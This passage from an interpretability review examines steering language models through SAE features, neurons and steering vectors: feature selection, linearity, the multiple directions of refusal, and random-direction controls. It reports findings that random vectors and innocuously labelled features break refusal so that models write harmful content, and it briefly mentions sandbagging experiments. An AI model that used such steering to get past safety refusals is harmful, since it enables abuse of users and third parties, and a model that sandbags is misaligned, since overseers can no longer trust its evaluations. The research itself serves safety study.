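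Zeng and colleagues' result suggests that some features steer badly because of how researchers trained the SAE. It isn't evidence for choosing features by effect, because they chose theirs by activation. The result also doesn't quite show that amplifying a harmful feature makes a model harmful. GPT-4o judged which response was better, and a needless refusal is worse than a helpful answer. The win rate could therefore have fallen because the harmful features made the model refuse, as the unsafe-code feature did.

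### Whether interpretable features steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with features that are easy to describe are also good for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each one on interpretability and steering. The interpretability score measured how well a language model could use the labels of an SAE's features to predict which new texts would activate them. They calculated the steering score using AxBench's method.

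They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with hundreds of active features per token. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that sparsity made little difference to steering when they selected features using people's tags.

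Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score in all three models:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The averages in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, so the 52.52% figure may come from averaging over individual SAEs. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which would make any selection method look somewhat better than it is.

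After this selection, interpretability no longer predicted how much an SAE gained, with a coefficient of −0.069. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. This conclusion is too strong because they compared interpretability with the percentage gain rather than the final score, and an SAE that already steers well has less room to gain. They also compared whole SAEs, so the study can't show whether features that are easier to describe steer better than others in the same SAE.

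### Predicting the push from geometry

Testing every feature takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know beforehand which ones are likely to fail. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this using only the SAE's decoder directions.

They selected features that fire more often on harmful prompts than on neutral text and that have some effect on the output. For each feature, they found the smallest steering coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. They then compared this coefficient with how close the feature's decoder direction is to others, measured by its average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest directions or by its similarity to the single nearest one.

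Features in crowded surroundings needed a smaller push. The rank correlation between crowding and the push needed, which runs from −1 to 1, reached −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Khan and colleagues also combined geometry with a measure of which features fire together to separate easy features from hard ones. The AUROC, the chance of ranking a random easy feature above a random hard one, was between 0.610 and 0.822, where guessing would give 0.5. The method predicts the order of the features but not how large a push each one needs.

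The proposed explanation is that steering along one feature also moves the model along similar features, called its neighbours. When many neighbours also promote refusal, their effects add up. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easy features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the refusal direction as those of hard features.

If this is right, the easiest features to steer with are the ones whose steering is least specific to a single feature. A crowded feature may need only a small push because that push also activates its neighbours, which may have unwanted effects. Khan and colleagues left off-target effects for later work.

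The experiment also fits the first view. Nearly all the features the researchers tested in Gemma-2-9B's layer 20, and all 300 in Llama-3.1-8B, fired on harmful prompts and raised refusals when amplified strongly enough. But the researchers didn't compare them with random directions, so steering strongly in any direction might also have raised refusals.

The predictions fail in some deep layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was −0.512 at layer 22 but indistinguishable from zero at layer 24. In Gemma-2-9B, it weakened to −0.327 at layer 36, where 46 of 100 features never reached the threshold. Some of this may be due to the steering strengths tested. The same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of the smaller model as at layer 22, and the output broke down.

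Over all 113 features in Qwen3-8B, crowded ones were harder to steer with, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma, with a correlation of about 0.28. Among the 98 features that reached the threshold, the correlation was close to zero. Geometry therefore gave some information about which features would respond at all, but none about how large a push the responsive ones needed.

Khan and colleagues attribute this mainly to BatchTopK, the method used to train the Qwen SAE. BatchTopK can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama SAEs also used it and showed a weaker effect in the same direction as Gemma. They mention that the Qwen SAE's training data left out certain unusually large activations, which could also have contributed. Either way, someone who applied the Gemma rule to Qwen would have favoured the wrong features.

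### Predicting side effects

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked which features would steer cleanly. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured whether steering changed token scores consistently across contexts and how many other features it disturbed in a later layer.

Statistics that take little compute predicted both consistency and disturbance to other features better than how often or how strongly the feature fires. The most useful statistic varied by model. In GPT-2-small, crowding mattered most, while in the small model Pythia-70M the best predictor of disturbance was how the feature's direction affects token scores. When Duan used the predictions to choose new features, they were better on both measures in GPT-2-small. In Pythia-70M only consistency clearly improved, and in Llama-3.1-8B the improvement was that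 the chosen features disturbed others less. In Gemma-2-2B the improvement was only partial.

The consistency measure used for this selection can miss reversals in a feature's effect. For each context, Duan computes the cosine similarity between the change in token scores there and the average change over all contexts, and then averages the absolute values. Suppose a feature pushes the scores in one direction in 80 contexts and in exactly the opposite direction in the other 20. The average change still points in the first direction, so the cosine similarity is 1 in 80 contexts and −1 in 20. Averaging the absolute values gives a perfect score of 1, whereas keeping the signs would give 0.6. Duan also calculates the signed version, but uses the absolute one as the main measure when choosing features.

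### Reversals that selection could miss

None of these selection methods would reliably rule out a case like the unsafe-code feature. Amplifying it after "In my experience," might well make words about unsafe code more likely, which would give it a high output score. The same feature could still make a model refuse partway through a job. The change-in-confidence method doesn't measure direction, so a feature that strongly promotes refusal could score as well as one that strongly promotes the unsafe act.

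The second stage used by Fang and colleagues comes closer, because it tests the behaviour itself. They start at a high steering strength and reduce it until the output stops repeating itself, so they test each feature at about the highest strength that leaves the text usable. Testing at that strength would probably have revealed the refusals caused by the unsafe-code feature. But someone who then lowered the strength to be cautious might have got more of the bad action, as Anthropic saw at moderate strengths in some settings. If they had instead selected the feature at moderate strength, raising the strength later might have produced refusals.

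Some evidence suggests that features chosen in one context also work in others. Fang and colleagues chose their features on mathematics problems, and the features worked at least as well on science questions, with an average success rate of 87%, and also worked on financial questions. But all of these tasks required the model to reason its way to an answer, and the target was a style of reasoning that it had not been trained to refuse. Hoang and Chatterjee cite earlier research in which steering effects varied with the input and the wording of the prompt, and were sometimes the opposite of those intended.

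*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Suppose researchers find a feature that links gender with profession and suppress it to reduce bias. The feature may have a different function in contexts where gender and profession are unrelated, and a different set of features may matter there. A better steering vector wouldn't solve this, because the feature's function changes between contexts.

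The usual measures of success don't distinguish a reversal from a failure, so it is hard to tell how often selected features reverse. Arad and colleagues count words from a list, most of which would rarely appear without steering, so the count can hardly fall. Fang and colleagues' judge records only whether a strategy became more frequent, so a "no" can mean that it stayed the same or became rarer. A direct test would steer with high-output-score features for harmful acts, at several strengths and in the middle of realistic tasks, and count increases and decreases in the harmful act separately.

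## Fourth view: a behaviour is not one direction

Choosing features by their effects only helps if the SAE contains a feature that can produce the intended behaviour. A fourth view is that there may be no such feature, because a model doesn't represent a behaviour as a single direction in which a longer vector means more of the behaviour. Better labels and better selection would then improve results on average, but steering would still sometimes have unexpected effects.

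This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a direction's effect can change completely depending on how strongly the researcher adds it, or on what else they add. The second is that a behaviour such as refusal depends on hundreds of features, so one feature controls only part of it. The second claim could be true even if every direction had a fixed meaning.

### Addition and scaling

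The linear representation hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that concepts are directions. Olah (2024), in *What is a Linear Representation?*, a note from Anthropic's interpretability team, argues that this wording mixes up two ideas. A feature might be a single line through the space of activations, or it might behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the mathematical sense much deeper, and gives it two tenets:

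- **Composition as addition.** A model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** A model represents more of a feature, or more confidence in it, with a longer vector in the same direction.

For example, if one vector stands for French and another for formal writing, their sum should stand for formal French. Making the "formal" vector longer should make the text more formal without turning it into a poem.

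Some known exceptions can still fit Olah's definition. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found features with more than one dimension, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, but each point on the circle still has a direction that the model can scale. Olah writes that it's "back to the drawing board", though, if representations break the two tenets.

Single-feature steering relies on both tenets. An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of scaled features, and the researcher then assumes that extra length along one feature means more of its concept. Much evidence shows that this often works. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says that empirical work overwhelmingly supports the hypothesis, but that other concepts occurring alongside the intended one may contaminate the direction a researcher recovers from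 examples.

### One vector for four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) reported two experiments on common language models, each designed to break one of the tenets. Hewitt trained steering vectors by gradient descent, adjusting each vector step by step until adding it made the desired responses more likely. A penalty kept the steered model's predictions close to its normal ones.

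The first experiment produced a single vector, v₁, and four sizes, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v₁ steered the model for only one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and each of the other three sizes steered it for only a different task. If scaling the vector simply intensified a behaviour, a larger multiple of v₁ would have produced more of the first task.

The second experiment produced two vectors that each steered the model well toward a different task. Their sum steered it toward a third task, unrelated to either. If adding vectors combined their behaviours, the sum should have produced both tasks together.

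These results are less mysterious if behaviours compete. Suppose a model can give an ordinary answer, with a score of 0, or show one of four made-up behaviours, whose scores rise in a straight line with steering strength s:

- A: 10s − 5
- B: 20s − 20
- C: 30s − 45
- D: 40s − 80

| Steering strength s | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5** | 0 | −15 | −40 |
| 2 | 15 | **20** | 15 | 0 |
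| 3 | 25 | 40 | **45** | 40 |
| 4 | 35 | 60 | 75 | **80** |

A softmax gives the highest score in each row a probability of about 99%, so one direction produces four behaviours at four strengths, even though every score is linear in the strength. Adding two vectors can also produce a behaviour that neither produces alone. If one vector adds 10 to task 1 and 8 to task 3, and another adds 10 to task 2 and 8 to task 3, their sum adds 16 to task 3 and only 10 to each of tasks 1 and 2.

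A defender of the hypothesis could therefore say that Hewitt's vectors are mixtures of several concepts, each of which scales and adds as it should. This defence works best when the tasks exclude one another, but a response can be negative about almost anything. In the toy example, A's score is higher at strength 4 than at strength 1, so if A were negative sentiment, we would expect the text at strength 4 to be negative as well as showing D. But Hewitt reports that each size steered for only one task.

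Whichever explanation is right, someone who tested v₁ at only one size would have given it a name that was wrong at the other three.

The experiments show that such vectors exist but don't show that they are common. A steering vector has thousands of entries to adjust, which leaves plenty of room to satisfy four demands at once. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and that the amount of linear structure in models is interesting and surprising, but objects to relying on it. Hewitt advises researchers to expect that a model may process any intervention in a complex way, and to focus on testing what the intervention does.

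### Whether optimised vectors are natural

One could object that gradient descent will find strange vectors if someone optimises for them, and that these vectors are weak evidence about the directions a model uses by itself. On this view, a difference of averages or an SAE feature is more natural because it comes from the model's actual activations.

Hewitt disagrees and gives three replies. Vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than the alternatives and damage the text less. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. Finally, anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt says this may well be possible.

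Research on refusal partly supports Hewitt. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made three refusal vectors for each of two small models, one from a difference of averages and two by training. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which connections between the model's parts carried each vector's effect. These sets overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random sets twice as large carried less than 10%. So trained vectors can work through largely the same connections as averaged ones. However, each of these vectors did only one thing, and a vector trained to do four may work differently.

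Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives evidence for both sides. Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts with four methods and checked whether the 20 SAE features that contributed most to each vector included one for the intended concept. They did in at most 0.4% of cases. The trained vectors changed behaviour most but were nearly at right angles to the SAE features for their concepts, which is a reason to doubt that Hewitt's results carry over to SAE features. But vectors calculated directly from activations did no better. They aligned mostly with formatting and syntax features, so they are a poor standard of naturalness.

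A push could be called natural if it moves activations to places they reach on ordinary text. An SAE feature at its usual strength would often meet this definition, but it would not at five or ten times its maximum, where Templeton and colleagues did much of their steering. Whether a push is natural depends on its size as well as its direction, so a feature's behaviour at ordinary strength may be a poor guide to its behaviour under steering.

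It remains unclear how often an SAE feature's main effect changes as steering strength increases. A few cases suggest that it can, such as the coffee-and-health feature that made Llama name coffee at one strength and hot tea at the next. But coffee and tea are both drinks, whereas Hewitt's vector switched between separate tasks. A fair test would take a random sample of features, steer with them individually and in random pairs at many strengths, and score every output for the same long list of behaviours. The share of features whose main effect changes would show whether Hewitt's result is rare or common.

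### Straight directions that interfere

Steering can be unpredictable even if each concept has a fixed direction, because steering along one direction can also affect other concepts. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption of fixed directions but drop the assumption that independent concepts are at right angles.

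The argument starts from the fact that a space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. Three independent concepts can each have their own direction at right angles to the others in three dimensions, but in two dimensions at least one pair must overlap, and pushing along one of that pair also moves the other. A model with more concepts than dimensions has the same problem.

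This argument shows that some overlap is unavoidable, but not that it is large. Unrelated directions in OLMo-3 typically have a similarity of 0.012, so a push of 10 along one would move the activation only 0.12 along another. Interference is more likely between related concepts, whose directions can be much more similar.

Gao and colleagues use overlap to explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. Each prompt has an ideal push, which is the difference between the model's current state and a state in which it would express the target concept fluently. This push is the sum of many concept vectors whose sideways parts cancel out. A real steering vector, averaged over many prompts, points roughly the right way but has a sideways part left over. Steering works easily if that part favours the target concept, but if it favours rival concepts, the target appears late or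 not at all.

Two vectors can therefore be equally close to the ideal push but have different effects. Gao and colleagues argue that a researcher can estimate how large the sideways part is, but can't tell from the same information whether it will help or hinder. They report evidence for this geometry from 100 concepts, several models and several steering methods.

If they are right, a single feature, however well chosen, will have somewhat different effects on different prompts. The theory explains Hewitt's first experiment less easily, because making a vector longer also makes its sideways part longer but doesn't turn the vector towards a different concept.

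It is also possible that linearity holds for only some concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of simple concepts and distinguished three situations. No steering method can work at a layer that does not yet represent the concept. A difference of averages fails where the concept is present but encoded nonlinearly, and works where it is encoded linearly and lines up with the model's output. The paper suggests that amplifying an SAE feature might help with nonlinear concepts. That seems doubtful because, although an SAE's encoder is nonlinear, steering with it still adds a fixed vector.

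### Eleven kinds of refusal

The best evidence that one behaviour can involve many directions comes from studies of refusal. Arditi and colleagues used harmful requests to find a single direction that controls refusal in many models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later asked whether other kinds of refusal use the same direction.

They assembled eleven sets of prompts. Seven concern safety: hate speech, help with crimes, potentially inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, two general collections of harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, that have no determinate answer, that ask for something the model can't do, or that treat the model as a person. For each set, they took the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it should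 decline and on ordinary prompts.

The eleven directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, at 0.917. The directions for incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous were almost unrelated, at −0.062.

Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B along each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The directions had similar effects. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the harmless ones. Most directions affected Llama similarly, but the one for incomplete requests raised its refusal rate to only 65% on harmful prompts and 70% on harmless ones. In general, the non-safety directions took effect more gradually.

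The refusals differed in wording. The direction for treating the model as a person made the model stress that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the directions for hate speech and crime produced moral judgements. A test that counts refusals records all of these as the same result.

### A shared core

To explain the similarity, Joad and colleagues looked at which SAE features in Gemma fired more often when the model refused harmful prompts than when it answered harmless ones. They kept the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each of the eleven sets. All eleven lists shared 591 features at layer 9, 517 at layer 20, and 421 at layer 31. They call the shared features a reusable core, with a long tail of other features that belong to particular topics or styles of refusal.

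A shared core can make pushes along different directions have similar effects. Suppose each refusal direction is an equal mix of the core and its own style, with the core and all the styles at right angles to one another. Any two refusal directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range Joad and colleagues found. A push of 10 along either one still moves the activation about 7 along the core. If the core determines whether the model refuses and the style determines how, both pushes produce refusals that differ only in wording.

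This example shows that steering along a single direction can change a behaviour even when no single feature represents it. This is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. Joad and colleagues averaged the top refusal features into one direction, which reproduced the effect, while a random set of features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

The core may be smaller than it appears, because a feature can fire during refusals without helping to cause them. The most widely shared features had labels such as "harmful content requests" and "disinformation", so part of the core may detect harm while other features cause the refusal, as the first view suggests. Several features also got labels about harm from one dataset and labels about the model's limitations from another.

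Removing a direction was less reliable than adding one. In Gemma, removing the direction for help with crimes eliminated refusals of harmful prompts, but removing any of the four non-safety directions left refusal rates of 34% to 45%. In Llama, at least 35% of refusals remained whichever direction the researchers removed. Joad and colleagues suspect that Llama has redundant paths to refusal. They also cite earlier work on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until someone suppresses the features before them. A researcher who weakened one refusal feature, saw no change and concluded that it had nothing to do with refusal could easily be wrong.

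A shared core can't fully explain every behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The vectors were nearly at right angles (the highest cosine similarity was 0.086), so a push of 10 along one moved the model's activations by less than 1 along any other. Yet steering with them led to the same change in behaviour, which the paper describes as a single axis of agency. The effects must therefore have converged in later layers.

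These trait vectors also contained many features. Half of the autonomy vector's squared length came from 48 SAE features, and 90% came from 228. The vectors for the other four traits were spread across even more features. A single "autonomy feature" would therefore account for at most a small part of what the autonomy vector does.

### How the SAE divides a concept

An SAE's features depend on its training as well as on the language model, and the training loss rewards some awkward ways of dividing concepts into features. The simplest is feature splitting, in which several features represent one concept. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in one layer of Llama, for example, and suppressing one of them leaves the other four working.

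A feature can look accurate and still miss much of its concept. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) distinguish a feature's specificity from its sensitivity. Specificity is how likely the concept is to be present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is how likely the feature is to fire when the concept is present. Labels written from the texts that activate a feature mostly reflect its specificity, but suppressing a concept through that feature requires sensitivity.

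Researchers had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to concepts behind well-known features of Claude 3 Sonnet, then checked where the features fired. The features didn't match their concepts perfectly. The researchers found some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic, but weren't sure that this explains all the mismatches.

Feature absorption is a less obvious fault, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as the sum of two vectors of length 1 at right angles, one for the word itself and one for starting with the letter S. An SAE could use a separate feature for each vector, both with an activation of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Or it could use a single "short" feature that points along the sum, with an activation of √2. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty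 falls to about 1.41λ.

Training therefore favours using only the "short" feature on the word "short", and that feature also carries the information about the first letter. The "starts with S" feature stays off on this word, so suppressing it there changes nothing. Its label still looks right because it fires on many other words.

Overlap also causes unintended changes in other features. If two feature directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a push of 10 along one raises the reading on the other by 6. If the similarity is negative, turning one feature down turns the other up. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two features in Gemma 2 2B with a cosine similarity of −0.82. Pushing one of them down by 10 would raise the reading on the other by 8.2, which might be enough to produce an effect that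 the researcher did not expect and the label does not mention.

An SAE may miss some features altogether. In another note in the same collection, Olah writes that an SAE with 13 million features had features for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about individual coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimates that the model has at least a hundred times as many features, most of them too rare for an SAE to learn. Suppressing every relevant feature in the SAE could therefore still leave part of a concept in the model.

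### An early warning from 2024

Researchers had already encountered some of these problems when they used SAEs to explain steering vectors. They fed an effective vector into an SAE to identify the concepts it contained, but often got features that seemed irrelevant. Mayne and colleagues found two reasons for this by studying a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

One problem is that a steering vector differs from an ordinary activation. It is much shorter, and subtracting one average from another removes the parts that all activations share. The constants in the SAE's encoder are set to offset those parts, so they dominate the result when the parts are missing. The most active feature for the corrigibility vector had an activation of 95.04. The same feature was also the most active for a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts, at 89.06.

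The other problem is that an SAE can't give a feature a negative value. A steering vector made by subtraction pushes some features up and others down. Of the features that fired on either group of examples, 51.2% fired more strongly on the examples without the desired behaviour, and the SAE would report these as zero. When two features point in largely opposite directions, the SAE can also report a push down on one as a push up on the other. In the pair with a similarity of −0.82, one feature seemed to be part of the corrigibility vector although it rarely fired on any of the examples.

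This finding is about reading vectors, but it also matters for steering with single features. If a good corrigibility vector works partly by pushing many features down, amplifying one feature can reproduce only a fraction of the vector's effect.

### The case for neurons

Some researchers think it was a mistake to replace the model's own units with SAE features. If the SAE causes splitting, absorption and missing features, one could steer with the neurons in the model's layers instead. A neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so that vector can be used as a steering direction without any extra training.

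The usual objection is that neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for this. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped discover the early examples, now attributes them to design faults in Inception v1, the vision model with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

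Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent oddities come from how a neuron changed during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single thing.

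*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one dominant role, but some had several. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE features do.

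In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron adds, which is the question that matters most for steering. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" both times. Its existing automatic description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

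This supports the second view's criticism of labels, and suggests that the effects of steering a neuron would be easier to predict if the neuron were named from its output. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off, and reports that such vectors steer about as well as trained ones. Adding the vector everywhere removes that switch, so the neuron's ordinary behaviour shows what it adds, but not what happens when the vector is added in contexts where the neuron would normally be off.

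A behaviour can also depend on many neurons even when those neurons have clear meanings. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally have meanings related to the fact. Suppressing one of them would leave others that serve the same function, as happens when one refusal feature is suppressed.

Larger models may make this harder. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. inneratom-ai questions whether Cammarata's optimism holds as models grow. For steering, the result suggests that one neuron is a smaller part of a large model's computation at any moment.

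Hewitt's warning would still apply even if Cammarata's hypothesis were entirely right. A neuron's output is a direction in the residual stream like any other, and a neuron with a clear meaning at ordinary activations may not have the same effect at ten times the strength.

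## Whether the feature matters or any push of that size would do the same

The four views all explain a steering effect by something specific to the direction: what it represents, how researchers labelled it, how they chose it, or how the model combines it with other directions. But a large push in any direction may disturb a model. In the sandbagging experiment, for example, steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly as much accuracy as steering with one for misrepresenting one's true capability.

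Steering with random vectors of the same length can show whether a side effect comes from the feature or from the size of the push. If the random vectors have the same side effect, the feature's meaning doesn't explain it, and labeling or selecting features better won't remove it.

### Random directions that break refusal

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) ran this control on a large scale in *The Rogue Scalpel*. The figures here come from their revised version of February 2026. They used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, and chat models that complied with none of them when unsteered. They added a vector to the residual stream throughout the prompt and the answer, and another language model judged whether the answer was harmful. Incoherent answers counted as safe, so the test counted only coherent harmful answers. When people checked 100 answers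 that the judge had called harmful, they agreed with the judge on 94.

Adding random vectors raised the compliance rate from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. In the main test, the researchers tried 1,000 random vectors on all 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time with a push 0.75 times the average length of its residual stream vector, and Qwen2.5-7B complied 3.8% of the time with a push 0.5 times the average length. A push of the same size lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by less than 1%, so someone who checked only general ability would have concluded that it did almost no harm.

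Korznikov and colleagues then steered Llama with 1,000 SAE features at the same relative strength, and the average compliance rate was again 4.6%. The features that broke refusal most often had harmless labels, such as "brand identity" and "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility". Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one request. The number that broke refusal on at least five requests is given as 353 in the main text but 668 in a figure caption. The lower figure is close to the 387 of 1,000 random vectors that reached the same threshold, as one would expect if the averages are equal.

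Better labels wouldn't solve this problem. "Brand identity" may accurately describe what activates the feature and what it promotes, but nobody would guess from that label that the feature can make a model write a scam email.

Testing each feature before use helps only partly. Even the most harmful feature broke refusal on just 35 of the 100 requests, and features that broke refusal in one category of harm seldom did so in another. If a feature breaks refusal on 5 of the 100 requests, a random sample of 20 has about a one-in-three chance of including none of those 5, so the feature would pass the test.

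The features may still be somewhat more disruptive than random vectors. The researchers added the random vectors at Llama's middle layer, where random steering did the most damage, but added the features at layer 19, where the SAE had been trained. In a smaller test that used a single request and matched the layer and strength, the features made the model comply 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors did. Perhaps later layers respond more to directions along which activations normally vary.

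### What a starting rate of zero hides

These models refused every request before steering, so a push that strengthened refusal could not have changed the result. The result therefore doesn't show that random pushes favour compliance.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its score for refusing is higher than its score for complying, and the refusal score is normally 5 higher. Suppose a random push changes this lead by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Half of the pushes then strengthen refusal and half weaken it, but a push changes the model's response only if it lowers the lead by more than 5, which happens about 4.8% of the time.

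The harm is just as real on this account, but the account suggests a different prediction for a model that refuses only about half of harmful requests. If random pushes strengthen refusal as often as they weaken it, the model's average refusal rate should barely change.

### Random features against a refusal feature

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make two small Qwen3 models refuse more often. They wrote one example of a refusal, listed the features active on at least five of its tokens, and picked the one that steered best. They then compared it with a random feature on several sets of prompts, including a mixed set of 572 harmful and 805 harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates on the mixed set.

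| Model and prompts | No steering | Random feature | Chosen feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | 41.7% | 0.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmless | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful | 76.0% | 1.2% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, harmless | 0.8% | 4.3% | 28.5% |

The choice of feature mattered, since one feature raised refusals and the other nearly eliminated them. The near-elimination of refusals also doesn't fit the made-up example, in which gains and losses should roughly cancel out when a model starts at 41.7%.

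He and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a model that wrote nonsense would count as not refusing. This may well have happened, because refusals also fell to almost zero when they pushed too hard with the chosen feature. They attribute that drop to disruption of the model's reasoning. They don't report how many random features they tried or whether the output stayed coherent.

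Korznikov and colleagues would count a nonsensical answer as safe, while He and colleagues would count it as a lost refusal. This difference could explain much of the gap between a failure rate of about 5% in one study and an almost complete collapse in the other.

The results suggest that many unrelated directions can weaken refusal, but that strengthening it requires a suitable one. This helps interpret Anthropic's test of the unsafe-code feature, which had no random-direction control. If random pushes rarely produce refusals, the refusals in the credential transcript probably came from the direction of the push rather than its size. That supports the first view, although a small Qwen model may be a poor guide to Mythos Preview. The result of suppressing the feature is weaker evidence, because a random push might also have disrupted the search for credentials.

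### Side effects that depend on direction

Korznikov and colleagues checked whether the features that broke refusal most often worked by pushing against the known refusal direction. The top 30 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with that direction, a level unrelated directions can easily reach by chance. The researchers conclude that steering interferes with how the model forms a refusal in some more complex way.

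A simpler possibility is that a feature could be almost at right angles to the one refusal direction that Korznikov and colleagues tested and still push against another. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well.

For steering vectors that represent a trait, overlap with the refusal direction does predict the side effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness from differences between average activations. They added the vectors to six models at several positive and negative strengths and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Depending on the trait, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by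 up to 50.

Only some of these effects match what the traits' names suggest. Steering towards sycophancy made the models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect of a model that tries to please, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak.

In five of the six models, the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this side effect. In the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained only 2%. If only the size of the push mattered, the similarity would have explained none of the variation in any model. The researchers measured the side effect as the attack success rate at a strength of 1.5 minus the rate at −1.5, divided by 3. This subtraction cancels out any damage that positive and negative steering have in common, so these results don't rule out a generic effect as well.

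When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part of each vector, the average change in attack success in the larger models usually shrank by only 15% to 25%, even though overlap predicts this side effect so well.

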